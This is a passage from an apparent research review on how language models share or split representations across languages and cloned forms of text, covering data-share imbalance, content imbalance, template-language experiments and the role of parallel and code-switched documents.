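Howe and Wingate cover a wider range of sizes, though all of them are small, and they say that splitting could disappear with scale. They trained their models on 6 to 5,000 times as much text as is usual for their size, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the splitting they found. They also compared English and Chinese models of 87 to 620 million parameters. Giving the two languages completely separate tokens made little difference to the loss in English, which suggests that a normal tokenizer was not linking them much. However, these English and Chinese models were undertrained, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about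 larger ones.

The evidence for the largest models is less direct. Howe and Wingate cite 2025 tests by Goldman and colleagues, in which leading models answering without extended reasoning often failed to recall a fact in one language when Wikipedia had it only in another. Split representations would produce this failure. But Howe and Wingate also cite Calderon and colleagues, who found that leading models can complete a fact in a Wikipedia-like passage and then miss it when asked a direct question in the same language. A model may therefore have stored a fact once and still fail to retrieve it from some forms of the question, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the representations are split or retrieval failed.

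## How the share of data in each form affects unification

Gaber and colleagues, like Howe and Wingate, gave their clones equal shares of the training data. Equal shares may make it hardest for a model to unify two forms, even though they seem like the fairest test. Schäfer and colleagues varied the shares and found that a model aligned two clones of English more closely when one was much more common than the other.

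The models were small and similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Most had 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters, and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. Before training, a program randomly assigned each passage to one of the two clones. Both clones therefore covered the same kinds of content without any parallel text, and only their shares changed from one model to the next.

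With a 50/50 split, perplexity was 26.1 in each clone. A model trained on half as much text in a single form reached 25.3, so adding the second clone slightly hurt performance, and the token efficiency (TEff) was 0.89. With a 90/10 split, perplexity in the rarer clone was 32.8, far better than the 48.4 of a single-form model trained on the same amount of text, for a TEff of 2.08. Performance in the common clone did not suffer (TEff 1.00).

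The model's internal representations of the two forms also became more similar. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching tokens rose from 0.02 in the balanced model to 0.28 in the imbalanced one, although the paper gives the second figure for a 90/10 split in one place and for a 95/5 split in another. Hidden states in the middle layers were already similar in the balanced model, so the biggest difference was near the output, where similarity in the tenth of twelve layers rose from 0.46 to 0.90.

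The gradients differed even more. When Schäfer and colleagues gave the balanced model the same sentence in both clones, the two gradients had a similarity of only 0.07, so training on the sentence in one clone did almost nothing to help the model learn it in the other. The similarity was 0.53 in the 90/10 model. Models trained on more lopsided data also did better on language-understanding tasks in the rarer clone after fine-tuning on those tasks in the common clone only.

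### What a token of the other clone is worth

The two TEff values are not directly comparable, because the maximum depends on a form's share. To put them on one scale, suppose that each token in another clone is worth $w$ tokens in the tested one. For a clone with data share $s$,

$$\text{TEff} = 1 + w\,\frac{1-s}{s} \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = (\text{TEff} - 1)\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For the rarer clone in the 90/10 model, $w$ is $1.08 \times 0.1/0.9 = 0.12$, so about eight tokens of the common clone helped as much as one extra token of the rarer one. The table applies the formula to the results of Schäfer and colleagues, who also trained models on ten clones at once.

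| Training mix | Tested clone's share | Perplexity | TEff | Highest possible TEff | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 50/50 | 50% | 26.1 | 0.89 | 2 | −0.11 |
| Two clones, 90/10 | 10% | 32.8 | 2.08 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Ten clones, equal | 10% | 35.7 | 1.67 | 10 | 0.07 |
| Ten clones, one dominant | 5.6% | 33.4 | 3.56 | 18 | 0.15 |
| Ten clones, one dominant | 50% | 24.6 | 1.15 | 2 | 0.15 |

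Even the best of these values is far below 1, so no model came close to full unification. But a dominant clone clearly helped the model predict the rare ones. The ten-clone model with a dominant clone was trained on only about 67 million tokens of each rare clone, yet it predicted them better than the equal ten-clone model predicted its clones, which had 120 million tokens each.

The dominant clone had 600 million tokens, the same as each clone in the 50/50 model, and in both cases the rest of the training data also came to 600 million. That other data hurt when it was all in one clone (TEff 0.89) but helped when it was split among nine small clones (1.15).

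### Longer training, larger models and a changing mix

The advantage of lopsided data grew with training. After 2.4 billion tokens, the rarer clone's TEff in the 90/10 model was above 3, while TEff in the 50/50 model had fallen. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model had lower perplexity in both clones, even though it had trained on only a fifth as much of the rarer clone as the 50/50 model. A model with about 300 million parameters also did better in both clones with a 90/10 split.

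In another experiment, Schäfer and colleagues gave each clone half the training data overall, but switched from a 90/10 mix to a 10/90 mix halfway through training. With 1.2 billion tokens, the final perplexities were 26.5 and 24.4, compared with 26.1 for both clones under a constant even mix. With three times as much text, they were 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 under the even mix, so both clones benefited from the switch. The second clone's TEff was 1.63 out of a possible 2.

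In this experiment, the lopsided schedule gave better results even though the two clones had equal amounts of data. This matters because a rare form might otherwise seem to gain from a common one only because it has so little data of its own.

In a more extreme schedule, the model trained only on the first clone and then only on the second. It forgot the first clone, with perplexity there exceeding a billion, and did worse on the second than if it had trained on that clone alone (TEff 0.47). Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the learning rate, which fell throughout training, was by then too low for the model to learn the second clone well.

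### Why a dominant form might help

One explanation is that the model builds circuits (parts of the network that perform particular computations) for the common form, then reuses them for the rare one. If *dogs* were nine times as common as *DOGS* in the earlier toy corpus, the layers would have a working rule for *dogs* early in training, and moving the embedding of *DOGS* to fit that rule would quickly reduce errors. With equal shares, the model learns both forms at the same rate, so it has no finished rule to reuse for either and may build two.

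The similarity measurements fit this account, and so does a test with word2vec, which has no layers shared between the clones. When Schäfer and colleagues trained it on the same data, lopsided shares did not bring its embeddings closer together. In the failed schedule, the first clone's circuits were in place when the second clone was introduced but did not help the model learn it, so some text in the common form may have to remain in the mix to keep its circuits intact.

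But this evidence is indirect. Schäfer and colleagues measured gradients in finished models, so the alignment could result from sharing rather than cause it. They also did not switch off a circuit to see whether both clones depended on it.

Limited capacity is another possible explanation, because a model without room for two sets of circuits would have to reuse one. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that this is why ten equal clones helped each other when two did not. A model of 11 million parameters also gained more from lopsided data than the standard model did, but so did the model of about 300 million, which capacity pressure alone would not predict. Capacity alone also cannot explain why a model trained on a 90/10 split shares more than a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text split 50/50.

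Studies of real languages suggest that model capacity and sharing between languages both matter. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) adapted small English models to twelve other languages. Enlarging the model from 180 to 572 million parameters helped most for languages with plenty of data. Training on all the languages together most consistently helped English and Northern Sámi, which had only 75 million tokens.

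A form with more training data might also develop more machinery of its own. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined two older open models, BLOOM and mGPT. Their hidden states distinguished languages in the training data more sharply than languages absent from it. This is consistent with data building language-specific structure, but a model can encode which language a text is in and still use one representation of water across all languages.

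### English and French

The results are much weaker for English and French. Schäfer and colleagues trained one set of models with completely separate vocabularies and another in which the two languages shared any token they had in common. French had these token efficiencies:

| English/French split | Separate vocabularies | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 90/10 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

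French gained from being the rarer language, and so did English when it was the rarer one (1.10 and 1.33). But when Schäfer and colleagues compared translated sentences from the European Parliament, they found no clear rise in hidden-state similarity. With separate vocabularies, gradient similarity was 0.04 at 50/50 and 0.05 at 90/10. With shared tokens it was 0.17 and 0.14, so sharing tokens mattered more than changing the proportions.

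This also casts some doubt on the clone results. With separate vocabularies, $w$ for French rises from −0.18 at 50/50 to about 0.01 at 90/10. That is nearly as large as the increase for clones (from −0.11 to 0.12), but alignment did not improve. Scarcity could explain the increase for French, because a model with 120 million tokens of French benefits more from general practice with text than a model with 600 million. Some of the rare clone's gain probably has the same cause. The change in the clones' gradients and the experiments that held each clone's data constant are therefore stronger evidence of sharing between clones.

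With longer training, the rare clone's advantage grew, but the rarer real language's advantage disappeared, and its TEff at 90/10 fell below 1. A larger model nearly doubled that TEff, so the effect of scale is uncertain.

Changing the mix during training also failed. With shared tokens, switching from 90/10 to 10/90 gave perplexities of 28.9 in English and 19.3 in French, compared with 26.0 and 19.0 for a constant even mix. Training on three times as much text did not help. A schedule that returned to 50/50 for the second half of training improved French to 18.5 but worsened English to 26.4.

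Schäfer and colleagues suspect that models of this size rely on surface patterns, which cloned languages share but English and French do not. Two scripts of one language fall in between, because they share grammar and meanings but a tokenizer may split their words in different places.

### More sharing can still mean worse performance

Even when a dominant form promotes sharing, the model may still do worse on the rarer form than it would with an equal split. In the main experiment, the rarer clone's perplexity was 32.8 at 90/10 and 26.1 at 50/50. What the model learned from the common clone made up for only part of the missing data. The model did better on the rarer clone with an unequal split than with an equal one only when it was trained longer or was larger, and Schäfer and colleagues did not find this improvement for French.

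Current models are also much worse at rare languages than common ones. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on 101 languages. Each question paired a correct sentence with one containing a grammatical error, and the model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Before post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, the largest model in each family averaged 97.9% on the seven languages most common on the web and 65.3% on the 36 rarest. Guessing would give 50%.

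Post-training lowered both figures by about three points, to 94.5% for the most common languages and 62.5% for the rarest. Because guessing would score 50%, the rarest languages lost 18% of their advantage over guessing, while the most common lost 7%. Rare languages also often have poorer text and less suitable tokenizers, so data share is not the only cause of the gap between languages. The rarest group also includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite.

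### Larger mixtures of real languages

Later studies have used much larger models, though most measure performance and not whether representations are shared. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose.

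They then kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added up to 135 billion tokens of English. This did little to hurt or help the other languages. However, the loss was a weighted average over languages, so it could hide gains in the smallest ones.

The same study also introduced languages in stages, for example by using only English for the first quarter of training. Adding new languages temporarily raised the loss each time, and the non-English languages ended at about the same loss whatever the order. English improved under some schedules, but Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the extra English text those schedules included. These results agree with the failure of the English–French schedules.

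They also compared English with Russian as the dominant language for Slavic languages and for languages written in Cyrillic. The two were about equally useful when the dominant language made up no more than half of the data. At 60% and above, which left little text for the other languages, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of English and Russian was best. Similarity to the dominant form therefore seems to matter most when the rare form has very little data.

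Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied equal shares at a larger scale. They asked how many tokens a model trained on a 50/50 mix of two languages needed to match the loss that a single-language model reached after 42 billion tokens. A score of 0 meant that the mixed model needed exactly twice as many, so the second language had neither helped nor hurt. Models of 2 billion parameters averaged −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. If these averages are on the original scale of the formula, they correspond to a TEff of about 0.90 and 0.84, very close to the English–French results at 50/50 from models less than a twentieth of the size. However, Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

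English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages but gained less from the others than they gained from it. Sharing became easier to see when many languages each made up an equal part of the data, as it did with ten clones. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages equally well requires a model 1.4 times as large but 32% less text per language.

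Very lopsided data can work best when one language has little text. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, limited German to 345 million tokens and tried mixtures from 50% to 99% English. The best was 97.5% English. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on the limited German text averaged 35.7% on a set of German tests. Adding English raised this to 43.5%, close to the 45.3% of a model with ample German text. For Hindi, the same method raised the average only from 37.9% to 38.4%.

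These results show that English data helps when another language has little data, but not that an uneven split is itself helpful. A 50/50 split would have meant repeating the same German text many more times in training, which is a separate disadvantage.

Two studies that examined models' internal representations found that the share of data in each form made little difference. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* compared models whose training data was 20% to 90% English, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder that also tracks how features affect later layers.

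*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found, in every data mixture, features common to several languages in the middle layers and more language-specific features near the input and output. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) concluded that grammatical concepts learned from unbalanced corpora generalise across languages as well as those learned from balanced corpora. At larger scale, then, a dominant language does not seem to prevent sharing, but there is also little sign that sharing requires one, perhaps because real web text already links languages in other ways.

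### Data share and individual facts

Whether a model can recall a fact in a given language may depend less on that language's share of the training data than on how often the fact appears in it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English, through about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. They tested 1,197 facts in twelve languages and estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its parts, such as *France* and *Paris*. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

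There were exceptions, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to transfer from English. In Catalan, the model correctly answered 384 questions about facts that seemed too rare for it to have learned. Many involved names or had few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so some may have been lucky guesses. The model's representations of these facts were closer to their English counterparts than those of rare facts it got wrong. But the representations of rare facts it never got right also moved closer to English during training, so alignment alone was not enough to produce correct answers.

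This study was observational, and facts that are common in one language tend to be common in others. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controlled the data more directly by continuing to train an English-based model on Persian text, after removing every mention of the people and things the model would be asked about. The transfer score was 39.9%, which the study interprets as a sign that some knowledge from English was accessible in Persian but most was not. English's large head start did not produce anything close to a single store of facts. However, the result cannot show whether the head start helped, because there was no matching model trained on equal shares of the two languages.

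No published experiment seems to have tested unequal data shares with injected facts. Gaber and colleagues kept the shares equal, and Blum and colleagues use "imbalanced" to describe models whose training facts were unevenly spread across languages. Researchers could test unequal shares by repeating Gaber and colleagues' cloned-English experiment with a 90/10 split and the same number of exposures per fact. If the cross-lingual equivalence score stayed near zero, a dominant form would help a model share general language skills across forms, but not factual knowledge.

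## What happens when the form predicts the content

Equivalent forms can have equal shares of the training data and still differ in content. Spanish texts, for example, mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. Blum and colleagues argue that this kind of imbalance in content is a main reason models split their representations. They tested the idea on models small enough to train more than a hundred times, using data they controlled completely.

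### Two languages made of templates

Each of the artificial languages is a set of templates, which are strings of randomly chosen tokens with gaps for a name and an answer. Each fact is the city or year of a person's birth or death. The two languages' templates normally share no tokens, but names, cities and years are the same in both. A real-language equivalent would be "Alice Brown was born in Bern" and "Alice Brown nació en Bern".

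Each parallel fact appeared in the training data in every template of both languages. Every other fact appeared in only one language and in only some of its templates. The remaining templates in that language tested recall within the language, and the templates in the other language tested recall across languages. The proportion of parallel facts ranged from 0% to 30%, but the total amount of training data stayed the same. Most models had about 2 million parameters.

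Recall within a language was consistently above 99%. Across languages it ranged from about 40% to 100%, so a developer who tested each language only on its own facts would have seen no difference between the best and worst models. The averages also hide differences between kinds of fact. One model recalled every year correctly across languages but often failed on cities.

### Why a model might learn the language first

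Blum and colleagues propose that splitting depends on two properties of the data: how well the language predicts the answer (informativeness) and how easily a model can recognise the language (extractability). Greek is highly extractable next to English because a single letter identifies it, while Spanish and Italian are harder to tell apart.

To see why informativeness matters, suppose that everyone was born in either Bern or Madrid. Language A has 800 examples with Bern and 200 with Madrid, and language B has the reverse. Early in training, the model has not learned where any particular person was born. If it ignores the language, the best it can do is give each city a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit per answer. If it uses the language, it can give the likelier city 80%, and the loss falls to

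$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The saving of 0.28 bits equals the mutual information between language and city. Once the model has learned everyone's birthplace, the loss is zero and the language no longer helps it predict the city. But by then the model may have separate hidden states for the two languages, and it may have attached Alice Brown's birthplace only to the hidden states of language A.

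This argument depends on the order in which networks learn things. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out that order exactly for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. They split the training data into distinctions, such as animal against plant or bird against fish, each with a strength $s$ (a singular value) that measures how much of the data it explains. Starting from a small initial value $\epsilon$, the network learns a distinction in time

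$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a distinction of strength 1 takes about $6.9\tau$ and one of strength 0.1 takes about $46\tau$. The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates birds from fish. A network with only one matrix learns all its distinctions at roughly the same time.

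The distinction between languages applies to every example, while Alice Brown's birthplace matters in only a few. By analogy, a model should learn the language distinction, when it is informative, before it learns individual facts. This is only an analogy because the formula assumes linear layers and uncorrelated inputs, and neither assumption holds for transformers.

Transformers trained on invented biographies provide more direct evidence. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that their models first learned how common each answer was overall. The loss then plateaued at the value expected of a model with no information about individuals, before the models began to learn who was born where. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. These biographies were in one language. If they were in two languages with different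 content, knowing the language would help most during this period.

What a model learns early can also slow its learning of facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that a new model learned more slowly when they gave it the attention patterns of a model from the first phase than when they gave it those of an untrained model. They suggest that the early patterns focused on the kind of question and gave little weight to people's names.

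*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) also supports the role of extractability. The study trained networks to output an easy property of the input (the value of one bit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other bits was odd). The networks eventually learned to output both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in their hidden states. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. *Representation biases* (2025) also concludes that learning order explains only part of the bias. A language that is easy to recognise could therefore dominate a model's representations for reasons beyond being learned first.

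### Changing the content and the tokens

To test informativeness, Blum and colleagues started with datasets that had equal data shares and less than 10% parallel facts. Random sampling had left the answers unevenly divided between the languages. For example, Bern might be the answer in 12 examples in language A and 8 in language B. To make the "balanced" version, they would add four examples about new people born in Bern to language B, bringing the counts to 12 and 12. To make the "imbalanced" version, they would add the same four to language A, bringing the counts to 16 and 8. Both versions therefore contain the same new facts and the same number of parallel facts, and differ only in which language states the new ones.

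Recall across languages was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Equalising the content improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages. As expected, with no parallel facts, language quickly came to explain much of the variation in the imbalanced model's hidden states. That share later shrank but remained larger than in the balanced model.

"Balanced" here refers only to the balance of content. Most of these experiments kept the data shares at 50/50, so they cannot show whether a dominant form helps. The results also suggest another reason why parallel facts promote transfer. Stating a fact in both languages shows the model directly that two phrasings have the same answer, but it also makes the language a little less useful for predicting answers.

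For extractability, they compared three ways of writing the same data:

- a word tokenizer, with which almost every template word reveals the language;
- a character tokenizer with all templates in lower case, so that the model has to read several characters to recognise the language;
- the same character tokenizer with one language's templates in lower case and the other's in capitals.

At any proportion of parallel facts, the all-lower-case models transferred best. The comparison with capitals is the best controlled, because the tokenizer and the sentences are the same. However, capitals both make the language obvious and remove the shared letters that could act as anchors, so the result fits the rotation argument about separate tokens as well as it fits extractability.

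Another experiment avoided this problem by using templates in which no single token revealed the language. Adding templates made them harder to sort into two languages, and recall across languages improved substantially. More phrasings may help for a different reason, though, because varied wording also helps models learn a fact independently of any one sentence.

Blum and colleagues report that ten times as many events did not improve transfer, which the informativeness account does not easily explain. A sample dataset has 2,000 events, about half of them births, spread over 100 cities. With about ten births per city, a split of 7 to 3 or worse between the languages happens by chance about a third of the time. With ten times as many events, such lopsided splits would almost disappear and the language would predict much less, so the account implies that transfer should improve. Learning ten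 times as many facts is also harder, which may have cancelled the benefit, but Blum and colleagues did not test this. Training for ten times as long did not help either.

### Can early unification predict later recall?

Blum and colleagues compared two models trained on the same facts with the same data shares, one with 30% parallel facts and the other with 8%. The 8% model went through an early phase in which its hidden states were grouped by language more than by answer, most visibly in the lowest layers. It never reached perfect recall across languages, while the 30% model did.

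Across many training runs, the language unification score correlated with recall across languages at 0.97 when computed from hidden states and at 0.94 when computed from gradients. These correlations don't show that unification causes recall, since the runs also differed in their proportion of parallel facts, which correlated strongly with recall. The score is still useful because computing it requires only training examples. In a set of 110 runs, choosing the model with the highest score worked about as well as choosing one based on a small test set of cross-language questions. Unlike the main experiments, these runs included data shares as uneven as 20 to 1.

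In the template models, the score and the behaviour happened to agree closely, but Lampinen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about applying the score elsewhere. A text's language can dominate similarity measurements merely because it is easy to represent, even when the model uses one set of facts for both languages.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Blum and colleagues examined four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each language, they collected the tokens each model's tokenizer used for 2,000 translated sentences and measured their Jaccard overlap with the English tokens. This overlap correlated with how consistently the model answered factual questions in English and the other language. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models.

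With other languages as the starting point, vocabulary overlap explained about 69% of the variation for Spanish and German but less than 1% for Japanese and Chinese. Languages that share tokens with English also tend to share its names and alphabet, and many are closely related to it, so this check cannot isolate the effect of extractability.

### When names have different tokens

The template languages make transfer easier than it often is in practice, because *Alice Brown* and *Bern* are tokenized identically in both. Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic scripts would share a year such as 1911, but *Bern* becomes *Берн* in Cyrillic. The template languages also have no grammar, and every question asks for a single stored fact.

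Gaber and colleagues' data had no such shared names, because they transliterated the invented names into Arabic and gave every token in their cloned English a separate number. Their clones failed to share facts even when both copies contained the same ordinary documents and therefore had equal content. A second set of facts, about people with common first and last names, gave the same result, so the rarity of the invented names was not the cause. The cross-lingual equivalence score was 1.3% for English and Arabic and −8.3% for the clones with standard training, which still means no transfer on this noisier dataset.

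So content balance is not enough when names and answers have different tokens. The two sets of results may be less contradictory than they look. In the template languages, *Bern* is the right next token in either language, so the language matters only if it changes how likely *Bern* is. In cloned English, each copy has its own token for *Bern*, so a model has to track which copy the text is in to produce the right one, even if every fact appears equally often in both.

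### Why equal content can leave the matching open

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) show another way that equal content can be insufficient. They trained small transformers on arithmetic in two languages with no tokens in common. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Both languages had the same problems, so a problem's language didn't help predict its content.

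The models learned addition almost perfectly and used nearly the same part of their hidden states for both languages. Removing the directions used for answers in one language destroyed performance in the other. But the hidden states for the same number in the two languages were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.015.

Sums alone do not determine which symbol stands for which number. On a clock with five hours, doubling every number turns $1 + 2 = 3$ into $2 + 4 = 1$, which is also true, so someone who saw only sums in an unknown language could not tell whether a symbol meant 1 or 2. With 113 numbers and separate tokens for inputs and answers, there are 12,656 ways to renumber everything and keep every sum correct.

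Other operations rule some of these out. A number minus itself is always zero, so subtraction identifies zero. Taking the larger of two numbers identifies all of them, because doubling turns "the larger of 2 and 3 is 3" into "the larger of 4 and 1 is 1", which is false. Riemenschneider and Frank then trained the models further in one language to recognise a particular answer, and tested them in the other, where guessing would score 50%:

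| Operations learned | Possible renumberings | Similarity of zero | Similarity of other numbers | Accuracy for zero | Accuracy for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition, twice | 12,656 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and larger number | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

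A second copy of addition made little difference, so the gains did not come from the model having more to learn. The alignment was still incomplete. Even with the last pair of operations, reading the model's answer in one language with the other language's tokens gave the correct result only 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

This may also explain why years transferred better than cities in the template languages. Blum and colleagues drew birth years and death years from separate lists, so a template whose answers include 1911 can only be about one of the two. They drew birth and death cities from the same list of 100, so without parallel facts the model has little evidence of whether a template in the second language asks where someone was born or where they died. Some failures on cities may therefore come from ambiguous data rather than from a model that learned to separate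 the languages too early.

Ordinary text contains far more relations than arithmetic, which should make more concepts identifiable. But Gaber and colleagues' models did not match the copies in cloned English, even though it had all the relations of real English.

### Uneven content in real languages

Content can differ greatly between languages. In the English and Persian web data in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, people and other subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 mentions in English and about 40,000 in Persian. For globally known subjects, the medians were about 196,000 in English and 35,000 in Persian.

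After the researchers removed all these subjects from the Persian data, the model gave the right answer in Persian for 41.5% of the global facts it knew in English, but for only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. A model with no Persian training scored 27.4% on the global facts and 29.2% on the Persian-related ones, so there was no sign that the Persian-related facts transferred. The 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts, because the model knew so few Persian-related facts in English. This is a simpler problem with uneven content than the one Blum and colleagues describe, because a model can't transfer what it never learned.

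Names can make transfer look better than it is. When the wrong answers were random, scores were higher on Persian-related facts than on global ones (55.2% against 48.7%), probably because a Persian name is enough to suggest an Iranian city. Mentioning the same people in both languages is also not enough to produce transfer. When the researchers put the missing names back into the Persian text in neutral sentences without the facts, overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, although the repetitiveness of those sentences may have contributed to the drop.

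Complete content balance would not always be desirable. For example, the right emergency number depends on the country, and the language of a question is a reasonable clue to the country. Blum and colleagues accept that language is a useful signal for such questions. Problems arise when a model also uses language as a signal for facts that are the same everywhere, or when labels such as refusals happen to correlate with language.

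*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that language identity could be recovered throughout the model it studied, but this did not rule out shared concepts in the same layers. *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) distinguishes separability, meaning that the language can be recovered from a representation, from segregation, meaning that representations cluster by language. Its title also reports that telling languages apart improves linguistic learning in speech models, so hiding the language from a model to encourage sharing could impair learning.

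## Parallel and code-switched text as links between forms

Even when two forms have the same content, the training data may not show a model which words match. Documents that contain both forms can show it. In the toy corpus of "dogs bark" and "DOGS BARK", the two blocks of counts had only zeros between them. If a writer sometimes changes case mid-sentence, producing "dogs BARK" and "DOGS bark", then *bark* and *BARK* both occur next to *dogs* and *DOGS*. With enough mixing they have the same neighbours, so they need similar vectors, and the blocks can no longer rotate freely.

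If parallel text contains "dogs bark" and then "DOGS BARK" on the same page, a transformer can predict *BARK* by retrieving *bark* from the first sentence and converting it. This is good practice in translating, but the shortcut works only when the original is on the same page. Code-switched text doesn't offer this shortcut, because *BARK* replaces *bark* and the model has to rely on the surrounding words.

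### Removing mixed documents from web text

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from the mixed-language documents in ordinary web text. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English and either German, Spanish or French, with 60 billion tokens of each language. For each language pair, they compared four versions of the data: the full web text, the same text without mixed-language documents, and the filtered text with either the parallel or the code-switched documents put back.

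About 2% of documents in the corpus mixed languages. Of these, 14% (about 0.3% of the corpus) were parallel, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionary sites and Airbnb listings. Another 72% were code-switched, including Pinterest pages, forum threads and product reviews. The rest combined unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

Removing the mixed documents lowered the average BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the code-switched documents, which were five times as numerous, raised it to just 12.4.

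The results for individual languages are less uniform. The table averages the two directions for each pair.

| English paired with | Full web text | No mixed documents | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.4 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 19.6 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 18.1 |

Restoring code-switched documents recovered about a third of the loss for French and half for Spanish, but none for German. The six directions average 13.8 with code-switching restored and 10.3 without any mixed documents, so the reported averages of 12.4 and 9.8 slightly understate the benefit. Each figure comes from a single training run.

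Part of the fall in BLEU came from models answering in the wrong language. Given 1,000 English sentences to translate into German, the model trained without mixed documents answered in German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on the full text. Most of the first model's other answers were in English. Its German answers were also worse, with a BLEU score of 7.7 against 17.4. They usually kept the gist but lost details, such as by omitting "immediately" or translating "kids" as *Familie*.

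Other abilities hardly changed. When a passage was in one language and the question and answer in another, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. On a similar test with only the question in the other language, it rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. Scores on understanding and reasoning tests did not consistently decline. In German, for instance, accuracy at choosing the most likely continuation of a short description was 34.8% with mixed documents and 35.0% without them.

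This stability is weak evidence of shared representations. Each question in the understanding and reasoning tests is in a single language, and the models trained on 60 billion tokens of that language, so a model with completely split representations might do just as well. Some scores, including those for recognising paraphrases, were also close to chance.

The models' hidden states are more informative. Shao and colleagues took 3,000 translated sentence pairs and 2,000 translated word pairs, and counted how often the nearest match in the other language was the correct translation:

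| Layer (of 24) | Sentences, full text | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, full text | Words, no mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

A model can match sentences across two languages even if the languages never appear in the same document. Matching individual words depends more on the languages appearing together, which is consistent with the vague translations. A sentence contains more clues than a word, and its topic, names and numbers may be enough to distinguish it from 2,999 others.

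However, all four languages use the Latin alphabet, so names such as *Toronto* and many related words can act as anchors. The filter also kept documents with less than roughly 2% foreign text, so a long English article with one French phrase could remain. The models therefore still had some links between languages, and the results may not apply to English and Chinese, or to two scripts with almost no tokens in common.

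### When one language is scarce

Contact between languages in the training text seems to matter more when one language has little data and a different script. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese.

The study distinguishes two kinds of code-switching, replacement and annotation. "We bought 苹果" replaces the word "apples", while "We bought apples (苹果)" annotates it. Both can involve single words or whole sentences, and annotation is in effect small-scale parallel text. Only 0.4% of the English documents contained Chinese, but about half of the Chinese documents contained English, often names such as *Microsoft*.

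Wang and colleagues replaced all the mixed-language documents with single-language ones. They also trained a control model that kept the mixed-language documents and used the same new documents to replace other single-language ones. The model trained without code-switching had a perplexity of 66.0 on Chinese Wikipedia, compared with 40.5 for the control. Its average accuracy on two Chinese tests was 32.8%, compared with 37.9%, and its score for matching translated sentences was 0.43, compared with 0.66.

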